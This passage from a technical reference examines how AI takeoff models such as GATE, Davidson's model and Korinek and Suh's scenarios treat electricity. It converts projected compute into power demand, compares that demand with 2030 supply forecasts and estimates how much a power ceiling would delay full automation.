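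number of chips ≤ power available to AI / power per chip

If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, 100 gigawatts can run about 71 million of them. Davidson's model doesn't separate AI chips from others, so an analyst must first decide which chips to count. The estimates he cites for the world's stock range from about 2e28 FLOP a year for separate graphics chips to 2e29 when the processors in phones and other devices are included.

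The cap also means that physical computation can grow no faster than the combined growth rates of power and energy efficiency. Davidson's upper figure for price-performance growth would then be hard to sustain. If each chip became 88% a year faster without drawing more power, energy efficiency would have to grow at the same rate. The hundredfold gain that Forethought estimates is left within the current paradigm would then run out in just over five years. Davidson expects a lag of more than ten years before price-performance grows that fast, and his model slows progress near the ceiling. The calculation therefore shows only that such growth couldn't last long without either more power or a new kind of chip.

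The 75% growth in the largest run's share of chips is much less sensitive to a cap on total power. Davidson describes a developer that buys most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and trains a system with a hundred times more computation than any before it. Those chips would have used electricity elsewhere anyway. A worldwide power shortage may therefore do less to delay the first fully capable AI system than to limit how many copies can run afterwards. A local shortage would hinder training more, unless the developer could spread the run across many sites.

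### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages and output as AI approaches the ability to perform every human task. They rank tasks by complexity, i, and assume that machines can perform every task below a threshold I, which they call the automation index. Capital k and labour ℓ produce an amount y of each task:

y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i is below I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) otherwise

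As in GATE, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is generally below one.

The automation index grows at an assumed constant exponential rate, in line with regularities such as Moore's law, the observation that the performance of leading chips doubles about every two years. The index passes the most complex human task within 20 years in the baseline scenario for full automation, and within five years in the aggressive scenario. Investment, hardware and electricity do not affect the index, so a shortage of any of them cannot delay full automation in the model.

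Korinek and Suh's production function includes neither the quantity nor the price of energy. They use "capital" for everything that people can reproduce, "including compute, robots, power plants, and factories." In the baseline model, this capital is uniform, and any unit can perform any automated task. The model doesn't distinguish chips from power stations, so investors never have chips without power stations to run them.

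In an extension, Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, M, which stands for minerals or matter:

Y = A × T^α × M^(1−α)

Korinek and Suh's paper classes solar radiation as a fixed factor and power plants as reproducible capital, so electricity depends on both kinds of input. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be the bottlenecks in the short term. They mention energy only as something that might ultimately be scarce in the longer term, reasoning that matter and energy are equivalent.

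The fixed factor, M, has a large effect even though it receives only 10% of output in Korinek and Suh's simulation. They add it to a scenario in which a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automated each period. Wages and output would rise forever without M, but when it is included, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarce and earns no more than capital.

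Rearranging their condition for the long run shows why:

K + L = M × (αA / (ρ + δ))^(1/(1−α))

Here ρ measures how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Capital and labour together end up proportional to M, and so does output. If M stood for the energy supply, halving it would reduce output by about 7% at first, while capital was unchanged, but by half in the long run. In principle, more capital could make up for the missing energy, but its return would be too low for anyone to invest.

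M would still be a poor stand-in for electricity in the years before full automation because, like GATE's fixed factor, it can't grow and has no particular link to computation. The price of M rises as output grows, but its share of income stays at exactly 10% however scarce it becomes. A shortage of an input with few substitutes would normally raise that input's share.

Korinek and Suh provide a better starting point in another extension, which treats compute as capital that can perform only particular tasks. Suppose a breakthrough suddenly makes many tasks automatable before any compute for them exists. At first, people and the new compute both perform those tasks, and wages fall as more compute is added. Once compute has replaced everyone in those tasks, the displaced workers move to tasks that machines can't do, wages recover, and the return on compute falls until it equals the return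 on other capital.

An analyst could treat power supply for data centres in the same way, as a separate stock of capital that compute needs in order to run. During a shortage, power stations would earn unusually high returns until investors had built enough of them. For the shortage to delay automation as well, the automation index would have to depend on the computation actually available, because otherwise full automation would occur on schedule even with no electricity to run the machines.

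### Models that name energy as a variable

Kim and colleagues' version of GCAM includes both the quantity and the price of energy. They also vary energy efficiency separately from the demand for AI. Their baseline keeps the energy per operation constant, and their fastest alternative doubles compute performance about every 2.3 years until 2035. Scarcer electricity would reduce the use of AI, but it could not delay automation because the model does not include automation.

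Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, propose a function for an economy's capacity to act through people, AI agents and robots. The function has separate variables for compute capacity and energy availability, alongside others such as human judgement and conventional capital. They argue that economic analysis should include energy because weak energy infrastructure limits how much a country can do with AI, even if it adopts the tools.

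But Gondauri and Batiashvili describe their study as diagnostic. It compiles statistics on investment, robots, data-centre electricity and jobs, and doesn't estimate how AI affects output. It projects no path, so the third question of the test can't be answered. Building a takeoff model from their list would also require specifying how compute and energy combine. A more realistic rule than free substitution would set usable computation equal to the smaller of the chips' capacity and the number of operations the available power allows. Under free substitution, a country in the model could make up for missing electricity by buying more chips, though in reality those chips would stand idle.

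| Model | Treatment of energy | Place in the model | Effect of scarcer electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Mostly omitted, partly in the cost of compute | Electricity price behind the hardware ceiling | Slightly slower hardware progress, mainly in later years |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | In the cost of compute | Electricity price behind the hardware ceiling | Slower hardware progress near the ceiling |
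| Korinek and Suh, baseline | Omitted | Power plants are part of general capital | None |
| Korinek and Suh, with a fixed factor | Omitted, but the fixed factor could represent energy | Input to the production of all goods | Lower output and wages, same date of full automation |
| Kim and colleagues | Explicit input | Joules per operation and an electricity market | Less use of AI, with no automation in the model |
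| Gondauri and Batiashvili | Named as a variable | Function for the capacity to act | No projection to change |

### When it is reasonable to leave energy out

The simplest argument for omitting electricity is that it costs little compared with chips. Electricity adds 10 to 14% to the purchase price of an H100, so doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of computation by about a tenth. By comparison, GATE's price-performance improves by 27.5% in its first year. Leaving electricity out changes little in the early years, as long as anyone willing to pay for it can get it.

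The argument fails when the quantity of electricity is limited. Suppose hardware accounts for 90% of the cost of computation and electricity for 10%, and hardware then grows tenfold while electricity stays the same. The formula for combining inputs gives these results.

| Elasticity of substitution between hardware and electricity | Computation after hardware grows tenfold | Maximum with unlimited hardware |
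|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 times | No maximum |
| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time |

The cost share is the same in every row, yet the gain ranges from almost eightfold to nothing. For chips a company already owns, the elasticity is close to zero, because a chip without power performs no operations. Over several years it is higher, since operators can replace old chips with more efficient ones. A factor with a small share can also have a large effect in Korinek and Suh's model, where a fixed factor that receives only a tenth of output reverses the long-run result for wages.

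Another argument is that energy supply responds to demand. A shortage should raise the return on building power stations, leading people to build more until the shortage ends. This is a reasonable assumption over several decades, and advanced AI could speed up the process. Davidson expects that billions of AI systems could design robot factories that double their own number within a year.

The chips needed to develop AI that could transform construction would need electricity before that AI arrived. It would arrive towards the end of the five years that full automation takes in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, and that most of the transition takes in Davidson's medium scenario. Korinek and Suh accept that the period of high returns on compute "may last long". GATE and Davidson's model both limit how fast compute can grow, based on the time it takes to build chip factories. The same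 reasoning would apply to power stations wherever they take at least as long to build.

Software progress provides a stronger argument, because better algorithms need no additional power. Davidson considers a case where AI takes over all software research while hardware stays fixed. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubled software efficiency. He thinks there is about a 65% chance of this, and that the acceleration would probably continue until software was 100 to 1,000 times more productive. Forethought estimates that training could ultimately become 9 to 15 orders of magnitude more efficient, compared with about two for current chip technology. If these estimates are right, a fixed amount of electricity could support a very large increase in AI labour.

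Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for his estimate is thin. One of his main examples is image recognition, where the computation needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. The number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year over the same period, which implies nearly three doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. Davidson then lowers this to about one, right at the threshold for acceleration, partly because returns should diminish before AI can do all the research. He becomes more optimistic again after allowing for research that makes AI more capable as well as more efficient.

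Physical computation grew rapidly throughout the periods Davidson studied, and researchers used it to run experiments. With a fixed power supply, they could run fewer large experiments, so software might improve more slowly. Some algorithms may also be useful only on larger machines. Davidson tests this by comparing chess programs from 1998 and 2021 at two levels of computation, and the result is ambiguous. The new program matches the old one with about 500 times less computation at the larger level, compared with 100 times less at the smaller level. But its lead in playing strength is about 800 rating points at the larger level, compared with 1,000 at the smaller level.

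In GATE, software progress doesn't depend on the computation available for experiments, so adding a power limit to the model would affect software progress only if it changed how much the planner spent on research. If experiments are as important as Davidson fears, the modified model would underestimate the delay that the limit causes.

The last argument for omitting energy is tractability, since every additional constraint makes a model harder to solve and its results harder to interpret. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors eventually to limit both production and research, but consider a model that fully incorporates both effects "beyond the scope of this paper." GATE leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, partly to keep the calculations manageable.

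How much this argument justifies depends on the model. If a model takes growth rates as inputs, as Davidson's does with 22% for chips, an analyst can apply a power limit year by year with little extra work. Adding a limit to GATE is harder because its planner would foresee it and respond years earlier, for instance by buying fewer chips and spending more on software research. The planner would also need a reason to choose chips that use less electricity. GATE's only measure of hardware quality is operations per dollar, so it would need energy efficiency as a second variable, with its own equation for research and progress.

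## Converting a projected compute path into electricity demand

An analyst can combine the compute path from a GATE run with outside data on chips and data centres to calculate how much electricity that path would require, without changing the model. The analyst can then compare the result with forecasts of power supply to check whether the path is physically plausible.

### The procedure

The conversion rearranges the formula that links watts to operations:

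power (watts) = compute stock (FLOP per year) / (energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) × 3.15e7)

It takes five steps.

1. Take the physical compute stock for each year. If a model reports only effective compute, divide by software efficiency first.
2. Divide by energy efficiency, using the efficiency of the chips bought in each year. Better chips don't reduce the electricity that older ones use.
3. Add the overhead of servers, networking and cooling.
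4. Check what the stock measures. If it is peak capacity, as in GATE, no further correction is necessary. If it counts useful operations, divide by utilisation to get the capacity behind them.
5. Compare the result with supply in the same terms. Forecasts in gigawatts usually describe the capacity a data centre must have ready, while forecasts in terawatt-hours describe energy used over a year. A steady draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.

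For the second step, the analyst keeps a running total of power P:

P this year = 0.7 × P last year + new hardware / (this year's efficiency × 3.15e7)

The factor of 0.7 reflects GATE's depreciation rate of 30%, applied equally to chips of every age. In practice, operators tend to retire the least efficient chips first, so the formula slightly overstates power.

The energy efficiency estimate has to come from outside GATE. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports the same rate for nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, with a confidence interval of 30 to 60%, but only 26% a year for a larger set of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023. Nvidia's B200 performs about 62% more operations per joule than the H100, which came out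 two years earlier, an improvement of 27% a year. So 40% is a reasonable rate for leading chips but may be too high for the whole market.

EPRI also uses a faster rate of 52%, which assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers within five years. An analyst shouldn't apply that rate to a compute stock measured in 16-bit operations, because part of the gain comes from calculating less precisely.

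Estimates of overhead agree fairly well. EPRI finds that the rest of the server roughly doubles a chip's power and that the building adds another 10 to 30%. Its figure is 1,500 watts per H100. Epoch AI lists a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent. Both figures fall between the average draw of 1,400 watts and the peak draw of 1,700 watts per H100. The calculations below use 1,400 watts, which gives 2.25e28 FLOP per year for each gigawatt, and convert to peak capacity only when comparing with supply.

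### What GATE's default run invests

According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The announcement of *GATE* puts the figure nearer $20 trillion. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI would capture much of that after full automation, so it can be worthwhile to spend enormous sums to reach it sooner.

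They also tested how much the model's optional additions reduce the figure. If investors greatly underestimate the benefits of research, investment in 2025 barely changes. If they also see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment falls to about 15% of world output. That is still around $16 trillion, compared with the $371 billion that Bloomberg expected the largest cloud companies to invest in AI data centres in 2025, according to EPRI.

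Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for this gap. They accept that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see, but they also take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Epoch AI advises against treating the model's output as precise predictions. The same caution applies to a gigawatt figure calculated from the default run, which is better read as a test of what the model's assumptions imply.

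### Why chip prices give the wrong answer

One shortcut is to divide the investment by the price of chips. At GATE's starting price-performance of 1e18 FLOP per year per dollar, a single year's AI investment of $25 trillion buys 2.5e31 FLOP per year, which would draw about 1,100 gigawatts. That would be most of the generating capacity of the United States, which EPRI puts at around 1,300 gigawatts.

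But GATE's planner never gets that much hardware, because adjustment costs absorb almost all of the money. Rearranging GATE's cost formula gives the hardware that a given amount of spending actually yields:

new hardware = (Q / a_Q) × [(1 + χ × a_Q × H × I_Q / Q)^(1/χ) − 1]

As before, Q is the existing stock, H is price-performance, I_Q is total hardware spending, χ is 4, and a_Q is two years.

If the planner spends $20 trillion when the stock is 1e28 FLOP per year, the expression in round brackets is about 16,000, and its fourth root is 11.2. Subtracting one and halving gives 5.1, so the planner gains hardware equal to 5.1 times the existing stock, or 5.1e28 FLOP per year. At chip prices this hardware is worth $51 billion, and the other 99.7% of the spending goes to overcoming bottlenecks.

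### A simplified case, year by year

The following example repeats this calculation for four years. It assumes that the planner spends $20 trillion on hardware every year and that price-performance and energy efficiency stay at their H100 values. The numbers are this reference's own arithmetic, not output from a GATE run. In a real run, the planner would vary spending from year to year, and research would improve the chips.

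The table shows two starting stocks. The first, 1e28 FLOP per year, is GATE's default, and the second, 3e29, is the highest published estimate the GATE paper cites.

| End of year | Stock, starting from 1e28 | Average power | Stock, starting from 3e29 | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0e28 | 0.4 GW | 3.0e29 | 13 GW |
| 1 | 5.8e28 | 2.6 GW | 7.8e29 | 35 GW |
| 2 | 2.2e29 | 10 GW | 1.6e30 | 73 GW |
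| 3 | 6.2e29 | 28 GW | 2.9e30 | 129 GW |
| 4 | 1.4e30 | 61 GW | 4.6e30 | 202 GW |

Without adjustment costs, the same spending would have produced more than 2,200 gigawatts after four years.

The starting stock matters because adding the same amount of hardware costs less when the existing stock is larger. When spending is very high, new hardware grows roughly with the three-quarter power of the existing stock. A thirtyfold difference in starting stock therefore shrinks to a little over threefold after four years.

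The amount of spending matters much less. New hardware grows roughly as the fourth root of spending, so spending $25 trillion a year instead of $20 trillion raises the final figures to 70 and 233 gigawatts. Cutting spending by 90%, to $2 trillion a year, still leaves 48 gigawatts in the case that starts from 3e29. Doubts about GATE's investment figure therefore weaken the power estimate less than they first appear to.

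The length of each time step has a large effect on the power estimate, even if every other parameter stays the same. GATE uses one-year steps by default, so the cost of everything bought in a year depends on the stock at the beginning of that year. If the stock grows continuously instead, hardware installed in January makes the next purchase cheaper in February. Recalculating the example this way gives about 155 gigawatts from the lower starting stock and 265 from the higher one.

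### Choosing the starting stock

*GATE* cites one estimate of 1e29 FLOP per year for the world's compute stock and another of 3e29 for all AI hardware. It reduces both by about a factor of ten because not all of the hardware could go to AI training. The reduction may be reasonable for estimating what a developer could train, but it is wrong for estimating electricity demand, since chips that answer chatbot queries also draw power.

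The resulting stock of 1e28 would use less than half a gigawatt. EPRI cites a RAND estimate that AI data centres had 10.7 gigawatts of capacity at the beginning of 2025, when GATE's simulations start.

Chip sales provide another check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives that total for January 2026, or 4.7e29 FLOP per year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Dividing by 3.3 gives about 1.4e29 FLOP per year at the start of 2025, so 1e29 is the closest of the round numbers.

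The next table adds this case, followed by cases in which the chips improve. In the second row, each year's new chips perform 40% more operations per joule than the previous year's. In the third row, price-performance also rises by 27.5% a year, GATE's initial rate.

| Average power after four years, with a starting stock of | 1e28 | 1e29 | 3e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay the same | 61 GW | 136 GW | 202 GW |
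| Energy efficiency improves | 26 GW | 63 GW | 98 GW |
| Energy efficiency and price-performance improve | 34 GW | 80 GW | 124 GW |

The third row is the most realistic. Cheaper computation lets the planner install more of it, which offsets part of the electricity savings. EPRI reaches a similar conclusion about actual spending. It finds that operations per dollar and operations per joule improve at similar rates, so each dollar of AI investment requires a roughly constant amount of power.

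The same data suggest that GATE's adjustment costs are too steep for recent conditions. The world added at least 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or about 3.3e29 FLOP per year. With a starting stock of 1.4e29 FLOP per year and $371 billion of spending, GATE's formula would have added only about 8e28 FLOP per year, a quarter as much. Cheaper chips and purchases by companies other than the largest cloud providers probably explain only part of the difference. With lower adjustment costs, the default run would install far more hardware for its $20 trillion and need far more electricity.

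### Common mistakes

Four mistakes can change the result substantially. The table shows the effect of each on the case with a starting stock of 1e29 and improving chips, where the correct answer is 80 gigawatts.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Using effective compute, with software efficiency growing 70% a year | 670 GW |
| Leaving out overhead | 40 GW |
| Applying the newest chips' efficiency to the whole stock | 66 GW |
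| Applying the H100's efficiency to every later chip | 180 GW |

Treating effective compute as physical compute causes the largest error, and the error grows every year. It can also arise from data that appear to measure physical compute. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with measurements of how well chips run AI agents. On that measure capacity grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An analyst who mistook the first figure for growth in physical compute and extrapolated it for four years would overstate electricity demand almost tenfold.

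Published power figures don't always include overhead. The Decoder reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents require over 10 gigawatts, which is what they would draw at 700 watts each, the rating of the chip alone. A week later, Epoch AI estimated about 30 gigawatts for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Its figure is higher mainly because it multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre.

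Applying the newest chips' efficiency to the whole stock causes a smaller error here because the stock grows so fast that most chips are new. If growth slowed, older chips would make up more of the stock and the error would be larger.

### How much power AI has now

Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State, is the capacity needed to run every chip at full load, so actual consumption is lower. Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner projects AI servers will use 175 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 95 in 2025. Those totals equal an average of 20 gigawatts in 2026 and 11 in 2025.

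The growth rate matters more for a forecast than the exact level. Raw computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li. If the chips also became 40% more efficient, their power requirement rose about 1.85-fold. Gartner's figures for AI servers rise by almost the same factor, though they measure electricity use, not capacity. At this rate, Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts would grow to about 55 gigawatts at the end of 2026, an increase of around 25 gigawatts this year.

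Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter surged in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI's white paper uses four methods to forecast worldwide AI capacity in 2030. If investment in AI data centres grows by 5% a year, capacity reaches 60 gigawatts, and if it grows by 40%, capacity reaches 100. Extending the trend in installed chips gives 120 gigawatts, and assuming an aggressive expansion of chip production gives 140. All four methods assume 10 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 30 gigawatts by the end of that year, so the lower forecasts look too low.

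More recent forecasts are higher. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that AI data centres in the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, about twice what EPRI had projected for the country a year earlier. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a RAND forecast of 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. The RAND forecast assumes that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially.

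Forecasts from energy and property analysts usually cover all data centres, including those that don't run AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and Joule Post reports that the agency projected about 950 for 2030. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a figure of about 1,000 from the agency's latest outlook. The property company JLL forecasts that capacity will rise from 103 to 200 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*.

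| Forecaster | Coverage | 2030 forecast | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | AI, worldwide | 60–140 GW of capacity | |
| Ostrovsky | AI, United States | 100 GW | |
| RAND | AI, worldwide | Up to 327 GW of capacity | |
| JLL | All data centres, worldwide | 200 GW of capacity | |
| IEA, latest outlook | All data centres, worldwide | About 1,000 TWh | 114 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | All data centres, United States | 649 TWh | 74 GW |

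Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. The Berkeley figure, which Joule Post also reports, would give the United States about 65% of the IEA's world total, whereas EPRI cites an IEA estimate that its recent share was 45%. Ostrovsky's figure for American AI alone is close to the IEA's figure for the average draw of all the world's data centres combined. Even after allowing for the difference between capacity and average draw, the IEA expects much slower growth than Epoch AI does.

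### Will electricity supply keep up?

There are good reasons to expect a shortage. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the IEA's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres, and describes grids rather than chips as the real bottleneck. The 93 largest planned AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Ostrovsky agrees that companies have struggled to connect to the grid. Many have turned to on-site gas turbines, but Latitude Media reports a backlog of turbine orders.

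Announced capacity also takes time to build. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States will exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. EPRI considers it unclear whether the industry can meet its projected demand, because generation and transmission may not expand fast enough.

Ostrovsky nevertheless thinks that the United States will probably meet the demand. American electricity generation hasn't grown for decades, but neither has demand, so this doesn't prove that supply can't grow. Companies that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay more for power. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days with the help of gas turbines.

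Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when other demand peaks, the grid could support another 76 gigawatts. Developers can also spread a training run across several sites when no single site has enough power. Companies have reasons to avoid both options while they can, because idle chips are expensive and coordinating distant sites is technically difficult.

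The argument that developers can overcome supply limits by paying more is convincing for a single company but weaker for the whole industry. A company can pay more to move to the front of the queue for turbines, but the manufacturer doesn't produce more until it expands its factories. At xAI's pace, building one project after another at the same site would add about 0.4 gigawatts a year. Adding 25 gigawatts a year would take about 60 such projects under way at once, and adding 100 would take about 240.

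However, evidence from the past two years favours the optimists. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes rapid growth despite tightening bottlenecks, and chip data suggest that the growth continued in 2026. Unless many chips are waiting in warehouses, developers have so far found power for roughly 25 gigawatts of new hardware in a year, though they haven't yet shown that they can add several times as much.

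### Three supply paths

A power ceiling needs a value for every year. The three paths below start from the estimate of 55 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and assume different rates of capacity growth after that. They were constructed for this reference from the forecasts above.

The low path follows the IEA's latest outlook, which implies that data centres will use about 515 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, or 59 gigawatts more on average. Data centres need more capacity than their average draw, so this requires about 70 gigawatts of new capacity. If AI accounts for all the new capacity, AI capacity reaches 100 gigawatts in 2030, which implies growth of 16% a year from the end of 2026.

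The middle path starts from Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts for the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022. If that share holds, 100 gigawatts in the United States implies about 140 worldwide. If the share is instead 50%, as EPRI assumes, the worldwide total is 200 gigawatts. Growth of 32% a year leads to 167 gigawatts, near the middle of this range.

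The high path reaches RAND's upper figure for 2030, which takes growth of 56% a year.

| End of year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55 GW | 55 GW | 55 GW |
| 2027 | 64 GW | 73 GW | 86 GW |
| 2028 | 74 GW | 96 GW | 134 GW |
| 2029 | 86 GW | 126 GW | 209 GW |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 167 GW | 326 GW |

The low path is pessimistic for the near term, with the industry adding only 9 gigawatts in 2027 after about 25 in 2026. The high path requires much faster construction later, with 117 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030 alone. Even the high path falls short of what chip makers would need if sales kept growing at their recent rate. With computing capacity rising 2.5-fold a year and chips becoming 40% more efficient, AI would require about 560 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

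The fourth year of the simplified GATE case ends at the end of 2028. Comparing the case with these paths requires converting its average power to peak capacity, which adds about a fifth. With improving chips, the three starting stocks then require 41, 98 and 150 gigawatts. Every path provides enough for the lowest requirement, but none provides enough for the highest. The best-supported starting stock, 1e29, needs almost exactly what the middle path provides in 2028.

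## Adding a power ceiling and reading off the delay to full automation

Comparing a model's electricity demand with forecasts of supply shows whether a projected path is feasible, but not what happens if it isn't. In the unmodified model, the planner keeps training and running AI on chips that would have no electricity. An analyst has to add the power ceiling to the model's equations to see how much a shortage delays full automation.

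### Replacing the heat limit with a ceiling that moves

GATE already has a limit on usable computation, C_L, which is a constant based on heat. The analyst replaces it with a value for each year:

C_L(t) = power available to AI (watts) × energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) × 3.15e7

The efficiency has to be that of the whole installed fleet, because new chips don't make old ones more efficient. The end of 2026 is a reasonable starting point. The world's AI chips could perform about 4.7e29 FLOP a year in January 2026, and growth of 2.6-fold a year brings that to 1.2e30 by December. Dividing by 55 gigawatts of capacity gives 2.2e28 FLOP a year per gigawatt. If fleet efficiency improves by 40% a year, each gigawatt supports 8.5e28 FLOP a year in 2030, and the 167 gigawatts in the middle supply path support 1.4e31.

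Company plans are consistent with that rate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic imply that their power capacity will grow 2.5- to 3-fold in a year while their computing capacity grows about fourfold, so computation per watt would rise by 33 to 60%.

A model can treat power supply as fixed in advance for the first few years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, so projects already under way largely determine supply until about 2029. After that, a full model should let investment raise the ceiling.

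Modeling a power connection also requires replacing GATE's gradual limit with a hard cap, so that usable computation equals the chips' capacity or the power ceiling, whichever is smaller. The gradual function would halve usable computation when the chips' capacity equals the ceiling. At the growth rates used below, this would delay automation by about eight months for no physical reason.

A hard cap can cause trouble for GATE's solver, which searches for the best plan by making small changes and following the improvement. At the cap, the benefit of another chip drops abruptly to zero. A smoother formula avoids the jump:

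usable compute = (Q^(−n) + C_L^(−n))^(−1/n)

With n = 1 this is GATE's own function, and with n = 8 it is close to a hard cap.

| Chips' capacity relative to the ceiling | Usable under a hard cap | Usable with n = 8 | Usable in GATE (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% |
| 200% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 900% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

*GATE* gives an equation for the growth of effective compute that counts every new chip in full, but notes that it holds only when the stock is far below the limit. When the ceiling binds, the analyst should instead calculate effective compute each year by multiplying usable compute by software efficiency.

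The online version of GATE can't run this test, so the test requires a separate implementation of the equations. The lowest C_L the online version permits is about 6,000 times what the middle path supports in 2030. Measuring all computation in smaller units could make that limit bind, but initial price-performance would have to rise by the same factor, and the online version allows at most ten times the default.

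### How much electricity full automation takes

GATE's default threshold for full automation is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, or a training run of 10^34 with the maximum gain from inference. Dividing the threshold by software efficiency gives the number of physical operations, and dividing that number by chip efficiency gives the energy.

At GATE's maximum software efficiency of 1e4, the run takes 1e30 operations. H100-class chips perform 2.25e28 operations per gigawatt-year (one gigawatt drawn continuously for a year), so the run would need about 45 gigawatt-years. The world's AI data centres could use roughly that much in 2027 if they ran all year at their end-of-2026 capacity. At a software efficiency of 100, the same run would need 4,500 gigawatt-years.

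| Software efficiency | H100-class chips | Chips 10 times as efficient | Chips 220 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,500 GW-years | 450 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 450 GW-years | 45 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 45 GW-years | 4.5 | 0.2 |

The last column corresponds to the estimated physical limit for current chip technology with 16-bit numbers.

The bottom row is optimistic, because software in GATE improves more slowly as it approaches its maximum and never reaches it. With research spending unchanged, software's growth rate falls from 0.70 at the start to 0.25 after a tenfold improvement and 0.08 after a hundredfold one. Spending a thousand times as much on research multiplies these rates by only 2.6.

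The table also covers only the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If that ratio held, including experiments would make every entry ten times larger.

The time needed to move data between chips may limit a single training run more tightly than electricity does. *GATE* cites work suggesting that it severely restricts training somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP. A run of 1e30 FLOP falls within that range, and the 1e32 FLOP needed at a software efficiency of 100 is above it.

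The threshold is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Epoch AI permits values from 1e33 to 1e41, over which the default energy requirement would range from 14 megawatt-years to 1.4 million gigawatt-years. Estimates of the delay are more useful than estimates of the dates, because an error in the threshold moves both dates, with and without a ceiling, in the same direction.

### The delay rule

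Suppose two runs of a model are identical except that one has k times less power, and the ceiling binds in both. At any given date, the run with less power has k times less effective compute. If power stays constant, effective compute grows in both runs at the combined rate of chip efficiency and software efficiency. The run with less power therefore catches up with the other's earlier level after

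delay = ln(k) / (g_efficiency + g_software)

The growth rates are continuous, so growth of 40% a year becomes ln(1.4), or about 0.34. The rule also applies to a training run that builds up over many years, because its running total is also k times smaller.

With GATE's initial software rate of 0.70, a tenfold lower ceiling delays full automation by 2.30 / 1.04, or 2.2 years. GATE's equation uses 0.70 as a continuous rate, which doubles efficiency every year, but the number comes from a doubling every 16 months. At that pace, the continuous rate would be about 0.53 and the delay 2.7 years.

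| Chip efficiency growth | Software growth | Delay with half the power | Delay with a tenth of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.34 | 0.08 | 1.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 3.9 years | 12.8 years |

The third row uses GATE's rate of software progress after a tenfold improvement, and the fourth uses its rate after a hundredfold improvement. The last row adds a slowdown in chips, which would have to come eventually. At 40% a year, a 220-fold improvement takes 16 years.

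Software could also improve faster than GATE assumes. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of current algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to tenfold a year. A tenfold lower ceiling would delay full automation by 1.6 years at the threefold rate and 0.9 years at the tenfold rate.

### Dates along the three supply paths

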